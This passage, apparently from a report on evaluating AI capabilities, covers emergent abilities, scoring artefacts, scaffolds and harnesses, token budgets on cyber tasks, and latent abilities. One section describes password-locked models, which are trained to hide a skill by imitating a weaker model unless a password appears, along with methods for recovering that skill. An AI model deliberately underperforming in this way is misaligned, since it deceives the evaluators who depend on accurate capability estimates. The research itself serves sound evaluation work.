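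A single skill can improve sharply as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 per cent. A developer who used small models to decide what to test in the large one might well have left out addition.

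Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's design was the problem and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3, using 540 billion parameters and far more training computation.

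A training technique, too, may help only once a model is large enough. In one study, training models to follow written instructions lowered the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 68 billion. Anyone who first tried the technique on a cheap small model would have had good reason to drop it. The threshold was not fixed, because another group soon got the effect in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears depends on the data and the training method, so it can change.

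### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of five tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), and the scorer gives credit only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *q*⁵. As *q* improves from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. On a graph of the scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the model has improved steadily.

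They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also added more questions, because a test with 100 questions can't show a success rate much below 1 per cent, and a weak model may score zero. On the larger test, every model in the family did better than chance. This is the rarity problem again, since a low success rate and too few trials had looked like a complete inability. In BIG-Bench, the large collection of tests mentioned earlier, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

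Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved even while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable one, and then gets full credit. When they scored Google's LaMDA on such tasks with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities the model assigns, the jumps disappeared.

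The reply is convincing for many of the published cases, but it doesn't give developers a way to predict the scores that people care about. An answer with four out of five digits right is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same lead author, found that the Brier score did not restore predictability on multiple-choice tests either, because results also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10 to 20 per cent while that of a wrong one rises from 5 to 30, the model now gets the question wrong even though the right answer has become more likely. On a set of science questions, training computation correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the log-probability of the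 right answer for about 90 per cent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent once the calculation took the other options into account.

Some tasks would also show a jump no matter how they were scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. This proves that real thresholds can exist, but the familiar examples of jumps may not be thresholds of this kind.

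Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, performance jumped, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could matter a great deal. Performance on a common-sense quiz, for example, improved steadily in one research project and erratically in another.

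Later the same year, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results at Apple. They trained their own models in a consistent way and fitted a simple curve to the accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks,

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy (adjusted for guessing where necessary), *C* is training computation, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. The curve predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much training computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K word problems.

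These two results conflict less than their titles suggest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that simple laws often hold under controlled conditions but frequently break down when models come from different training pipelines. The Apple team also fitted its curves only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. Its method can therefore forecast how a skill will improve once it appears in test scores, but not when it will first appear.

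Luck seems to play a part in when a capability first appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle longer sums than they had seen in training and a group that mostly could not. Average performance improved gradually with size, but the typical model's performance jumped. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. They saw something similar when they partly reset and retrained a real language model with half a billion parameters, though the skill in that case was largely answering in multiple-choice format.

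In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced such jumps inside the network. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using ten random seeds for each size. Some of the smallest models never learned a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, but all ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the network uses. Copying the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump reproduced most of the improvement.

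If large models behave in the same way, a developer could repeat a training run with only the seed changed and get a model with slightly different skills. Tests of an earlier checkpoint could also miss something that the final one can do. But the largest Pythia model in the study is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and larger models learned these skills more reliably, so the effect might matter only for skills near the limit of what a model can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which jumps reflect a real internal change.

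Both sides of this dispute study tasks that somebody has already thought to measure, and no curve can forecast a skill that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues argue that because people can give a language model any input they like, whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to try an input that reveals them. They tested language models as recommendation systems, which was an uncommon use. With minimal effort and very little task-specific training data, the models worked as simple recommenders, and the larger ones performed better.

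## How prompts, tools, repeated sampling and further training raise performance

People can improve a trained model's performance by rewriting the prompt, giving the model tools, building a scaffold (a program that runs the model in a loop), collecting many answers and choosing one, or training the model further. These are all post-training enhancements, but only further training changes the model's weights. A serious attempt to find a model's best performance usually combines several of these methods.

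### How much training a technique is worth

These techniques are hard to compare because they help with different things. A calculator improves arithmetic and a web browser improves answers to factual questions, and 10 points on one test may mean much more than 10 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

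1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and measure its score *p*₁ without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p*₂ of a model trained with the same compute, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute that a model would need to reach *p*₂ without the enhancement.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C*′/*C*.

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score from 40 to 55 per cent. If a model would need five times the training compute to score 55 per cent with the old prompt, the gain is 5.

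The third step may require a model that nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments and relied on results in other researchers' papers. When a small model with an enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, they could still calculate a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with under 7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

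These are some of their estimates. The last column gives the cost of an answer as a multiple of its ordinary cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on two sets of maths problems, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
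| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches among possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
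| Human demonstrations and feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. This figure excludes labour, which can be the larger expense. One technique used about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the training compute, but people had to check about 800,000 reasoning steps to produce the data.

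Extra pretraining improves most skills, while an enhancement often improves only a few, so a gain of 20 does not make a model as good as one trained with 20 times the compute. Researchers may also choose tests that suit their technique. A very large gain can also occur because extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it to improve. For the model fine-tuned on science papers, one calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million on hard mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates were implausibly high. They put little trust in any single figure but thought the whole set gave a fair idea of the typical gain.

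The survey covers older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and even in 2023 the gains from chain-of-thought prompting looked smaller on newer models. Its figures show how much people could improve models of that period for very little money, but they are weak evidence of how much a 2026 model could still be improved.

### Prompts

A new prompt is the easiest technique to try, since it needs no engineering and no access to the weights. Developers charge for both input and output text, so a prompt costs more to run if it includes worked examples, which lengthen the input, or asks for written reasoning, which lengthens the output.

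The benefit varies widely by task. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with worked examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. On questions about everyday physics and the content of a conversation, worked examples helped only about as much as doubling the training compute. Later prompts improved on chain-of-thought for some tasks. One had the model write a plan before it started, and another had it generate follow-up questions for itself, which helped when the answer depended on combining several facts.

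Prompting fails when the model is too weak to use the method, as the small models in the chain-of-thought experiments were. It also helps less once a developer has trained the model to use the method unprompted. o3 reasons at length by default, so telling it to think step by step should help it much less than it helped text-davinci-002. A prompt also cannot give the model access to today's news or let it check whether a program runs.

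### Tools and scaffolds

To use a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format. A separate program runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Some models need training before they do this well. To make WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a browser to answer questions. This fine-tuning used about 0.01 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

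Giving a model a tool does not always improve its performance. Toolformer could call a translation system but did not translate significantly better. A model has to call the tool when it would help, write a valid command and use the result correctly.

A scaffold repeats this process. It gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. It may also store notes, divide a job among several copies of the model or let the model backtrack and try another approach. Voyager, a scaffold for playing the video game Minecraft, saved the code for each skill the model developed so that it could build harder skills from easier ones. Another scaffold connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and together they planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain for cases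 like these, because a language model on its own cannot attempt the task.

Scaffolds cost more to run because they call the model many times. They can also lower a model's performance if they discard something it needs. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which surprised its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

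OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness, or scaffold. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced old history with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

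OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, soon found a large effect too. In September 2026 it published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting history, it scored 99.9 per cent. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

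Those are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with OpenAI's features. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. There would then have been little hidden reasoning to keep, so a good part of the advantage may come from a better record of the game.

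ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness puts models from different companies on equal terms. The other score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, so it is the one to use for finding out what Astra can do. Comparing one kind of score with the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. (TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.) On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

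ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

### Many attempts, and how to choose among them

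A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a user can simply ask again. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, it follows the same formula as the search for a rare capability:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

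Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. They run *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − [(*n* − *c*) choose *k*] / [*n* choose *k*]

where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of different groups of *k* that can be picked from *n*. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model gets 3 of 10 attempts right and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts from 10, and 21 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 30 per cent into the first formula gives 83.2 per cent. That shortcut is too low on average, which is why the standard estimator counts groups instead.

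Researchers calculate this for each task separately and then average the results, because a model that scores 2 per cent by always solving the same one problem in fifty gains nothing from extra attempts.

Even when pass@100 is 87 per cent, only about two of the user's 100 answers are correct. If she cannot recognise a correct one and picks at random, her chance of being right is still 2 per cent. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones will accept, on average, 2 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones, so picking at random from those gives her a 29 per cent chance. She still loses most of the benefit of repeated sampling, even though the checker is right about 95 per cent of the time, because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones.

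Answers are easier to check in programming, where people can often run tests, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated thousands of programs for each problem and threw out those that failed the examples in the question. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. According to Davidson and colleagues, the extra attempts helped as much as increasing training compute more than 100-fold.

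Where no such check exists, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. This works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, so it would fail in the 2 per cent example if one wrong answer appeared ten times. Another is to train a second model, a verifier, to judge the answers. On school mathematics problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier choosing from 100 answers beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one.

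Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tried to measure how much performance ordinary tests miss by using one model and one attempt. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 tests, in areas including coding, medicine and reasoning. For each test, they compared the best single model with two ideal alternatives. The error rate would fall by 54 per cent on average if somebody knew in advance which model was most likely to get each question right and asked only that one. Running every model ten times and always picking out a correct answer when there was one would cut it by 82 per cent.

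The 54 per cent figure includes a correction for luck. Two models may each get a question right half the time, but in ten attempts one of them may happen to get it right seven times. A researcher who picks that model as the better one and credits it with 70 per cent overestimates its accuracy. Fowler and colleagues estimated how fast this error shrinks as the number of attempts grows and subtracted it.

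The 82 per cent figure is much harder to use. It assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. It also takes 210 attempts at each question. The abstract describes the comparison as being at matched cost, but the paper's own figures show the average cost rising from $0.17 to $9.34, or about 55 times. (More economical methods, such as stopping at the first correct answer, would reduce this.)

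An average of percentage reductions also gives a lot of weight to tests that were nearly solved already. On one Python test, accuracy rose from 97.4 to 100 per cent, which counts as a 100 per cent reduction in errors. Average accuracy across all 16 tests rose from 82.4 to 95.2 per cent, which works out to a reduction in errors of about 73 per cent. Multiple-choice tests are another problem, because repeated guessing can produce the right answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions that normally offer four options, and 21 random guesses would include the right option more than 99 per cent of the time. With a perfect judge choosing among the answers, a score of 100 per cent on such a test is very weak evidence of what the models can do.

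Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model has to complete practical jobs on a computer, is more convincing because random guessing would rarely help. The best single model completed 40.8 per cent of the tasks, while at least one attempt in the full set succeeded on 74.2 per cent, at about 47 times the cost. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company known for software that chooses among models, so they have a commercial reason to want a large gap between those two figures. The result is best read as an upper limit on what selecting among attempts could add, and it does not show how close a real checker could get to that limit.

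### Further training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people, a model trained to predict people's judgements, or a program that checks the answer.

The gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the data. In one coding experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model solved 7.5 per cent of problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on unchecked solutions written by a larger model raised this to 21.5 per cent. When the researchers ran the solutions first and used only those that worked, it reached 38.2 per cent. Learning from a stronger model is cheap, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

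Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts and a program can recognise the correct ones, training can make success more common, so later users need far fewer attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. Further training also requires either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer, and its benefits may not extend beyond tasks like those in the training data. The low costs in the 2023 survey should not be applied to the long reinforcement-learning runs behind current reasoning models.

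In 2024, METR, a testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals (and unrelated to ARC Prize), compared the effect of a developer's training with that of better scaffolds. It wanted to estimate roughly how large a safety margin testers should allow for later improvements. The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service, answering research questions with a browser, and making rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

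METR built four scaffolds. The basic one gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. The third added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for organising its reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

With METR's basic scaffold, GPT-4's base model completed 5 per cent of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30 per cent. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used the best scaffold. METR put real effort into improving the scaffold, but its best one raised the June version to 38 per cent, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two well-known open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably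 worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders will struggle to add much once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. The 25-point gain from OpenAI's training may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and had chosen some of the tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could sometimes do them. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and did not try several obvious techniques.

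How much a better scaffold adds depends largely on how bad the previous one was. Changing the harness raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points because the standard harness left out features that OpenAI's models rely on. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, since METR started from a scaffold that worked reasonably well. A tester who sees a surprisingly low score should therefore check the scaffold before concluding anything about the model.

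### How scores change with the token budget

In METR's experiment, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but newer models can benefit from far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs several attempts at each of many tasks.

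The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds 4 points, for example, the next 4 points take another 10 million tokens and the 4 after that take another 20 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern for seven models on two simulated networks that take many steps to attack, with no sign of levelling off.

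In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same scaffold and very large budgets on five other tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that share the same total budget. The ten attempts count as solving a task if any of them succeeds.

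| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (points) | One long attempt (%) | Ten short attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
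| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software tests, but its baseline is a budget of 1 million tokens.

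These scores also depend on how the answer is selected. A model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it hadn't been told which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 8.3 points without feedback and by 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. A programmer with a test suite can get such feedback, but someone asking a difficult history question usually can't.

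Splitting the budget among ten attempts helped most on the two tests that required only an answer. Work in a computer environment takes many steps, and a tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who always uses many short attempts could therefore underestimate the newest models.

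Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, but it means that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

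The token budget therefore greatly affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best current models have an 80 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also makes the trend in time horizons about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the past year.

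Extra tokens help only up to a point. On the 20-hour network, McFadyen and colleagues found that both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably could not get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, simple scaffold, so they could not tell whether the models had reached the limit of their medical knowledge or only the limit of that method.

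## Whether a late gain reveals an old ability or adds a new one

When a new method raises an old model's score, the ability may have been in the weights all along, or the method may have added it. Earlier testers missed something only in the first case. For example, if a developer trains a model further and it starts solving hard problems, an earlier test that found it could not solve them may have been accurate.

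Whether the ability is old or new also affects who can get at it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with very little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a model something new takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. But the two cases can look identical beforehand, because a model may score zero whether or not it has the ability.

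### Signs that the ability was already there

Prompts are the easiest case because they don't change the weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example, translating French words into English, a prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, GPT-3's gain from worked examples revealed an old ability, because the eight examples showed the 2020 model how to set out its working but did not contain the answers to the new problems.

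The same test applies to tools. When Toolformer multiplies two large numbers with a calculator, the calculator does the multiplication, and the model only determines when to call it and what to enter. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, the tool only ran the code, so the knowledge of route-finding came from the model's weights. A user can feasibly set up either combination, so both count as capabilities in the broad sense. But a test without tools would have missed knowledge already in the weights only in Astra's case.

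An occasional success before further training is also good evidence that the ability was already there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a known Linux flaw in 3 of 100 runs. If more training had raised that to 50, the training would seem to have made an existing skill more reliable. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Fine-tuning is the difficult case because it changes the weights. A common rule of thumb is that if very little training is enough, the ability was probably there already. Donoway and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the excess description length:

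EDL = sum over the training examples of (loss on the example before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Researchers can express the loss in bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that is certain of it has a loss of zero. The sum estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the training data.

Suppose two models start out guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and fine-tuning lowers both to 0.1. The first stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.1, so it has absorbed about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, and its loss averages 0.45 bits above its final level, so it has absorbed about 4,500 bits. Nine bits can hardly contain a whole new skill, so the first model probably needed to learn only which of its existing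 skills to use.

The measure is hard to interpret because a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format, and because the result depends on the training method. No obvious number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching one. Still, the extremes are fairly clear. WebGPT learned to use a browser with very little fine-tuning, so it probably relied mostly on language skills that GPT-3 already had. Fine-tuning the model on science papers used a share of its original training compute about a thousand times as large as WebGPT's, and that model probably learned a good deal of new mathematics.

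### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which abilities were already in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities in a model themselves. They fine-tuned it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

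The researchers had DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, on programming, competition mathematics and explaining mistakes in code. They used Mistral-7B for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The programming task had 3,837 problems and the mathematics task had 12,500.

On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a whole program. On the code-explanation task, the model improved quickly but never reached the level it showed with the password.

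The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked model did better than Llama but often stayed far below its hidden level, no matter how many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

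Unlocking one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did much less to unlock the others.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but a checker can recognise one. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This often recovered most of the ability if the locked model sometimes gave a good answer. It worked less well in mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very bad, and it failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens. The researchers knew that the ability was present in all these experiments, so a failure of reinforcement learning does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

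Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues followed this up in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested ordinary password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, made with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. They recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

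It is doubtful that natural latent abilities behave like these. They could be harder to recover than the headline figures imply, for two reasons. First, Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models directly on good answers, which may have made the hidden behaviour unusually easy to recover. A model may never have had such training in a natural ability. Second, they found in small models, with 18 million parameters, that removing a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations as removing one added by fine-tuning.

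But the locked models' abilities were harder to bring out by prompting than a natural case, GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic. Worked examples in the prompt brought out GPT-3's arithmetic straight away but did nothing for the locked models. Of the prompts the researchers tried, only those containing something very close to the password helped. The locked models are therefore better evidence about whether fine-tuning can recover an ability that prompting has missed than about how often prompting will miss one.

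### Image models that learned a concept before prompts could show it

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a latent ability that nobody had deliberately put in the models. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. In some of their five runs, ordinary prompts produced the right picture nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others such prompts never worked reliably.

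The researchers also tried two less ordinary methods on checkpoints saved during training. One added or subtracted the internal signal for a concept such as blue. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than the model had seen. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but neither worked much before that. If the methods had supplied the ability themselves, they should have worked on the earlier checkpoints too.

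In another test, they took the part of the finished model that reads the prompt and put it into earlier checkpoints. These checkpoints began to produce the right picture at about the same point in training. So the model seems to have first learned to combine size and colour, and later to connect this skill to ordinary prompts.

The gap can be much longer than 2,000 steps. A model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, failed to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts throughout 2 million training steps. With the internal method, its accuracy rose at about 500,000 steps. These are small models with a handful of simple concepts, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that larger generative models behave the same way. Their experiment still shows that a latent ability can arise in ordinary training, without anybody trying to hide it.

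### Reinforcement learning and the base model's rare successes

Current reasoning models owe much of their performance to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If this training only makes rare successes more common, a base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, before and after training. The comparison used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

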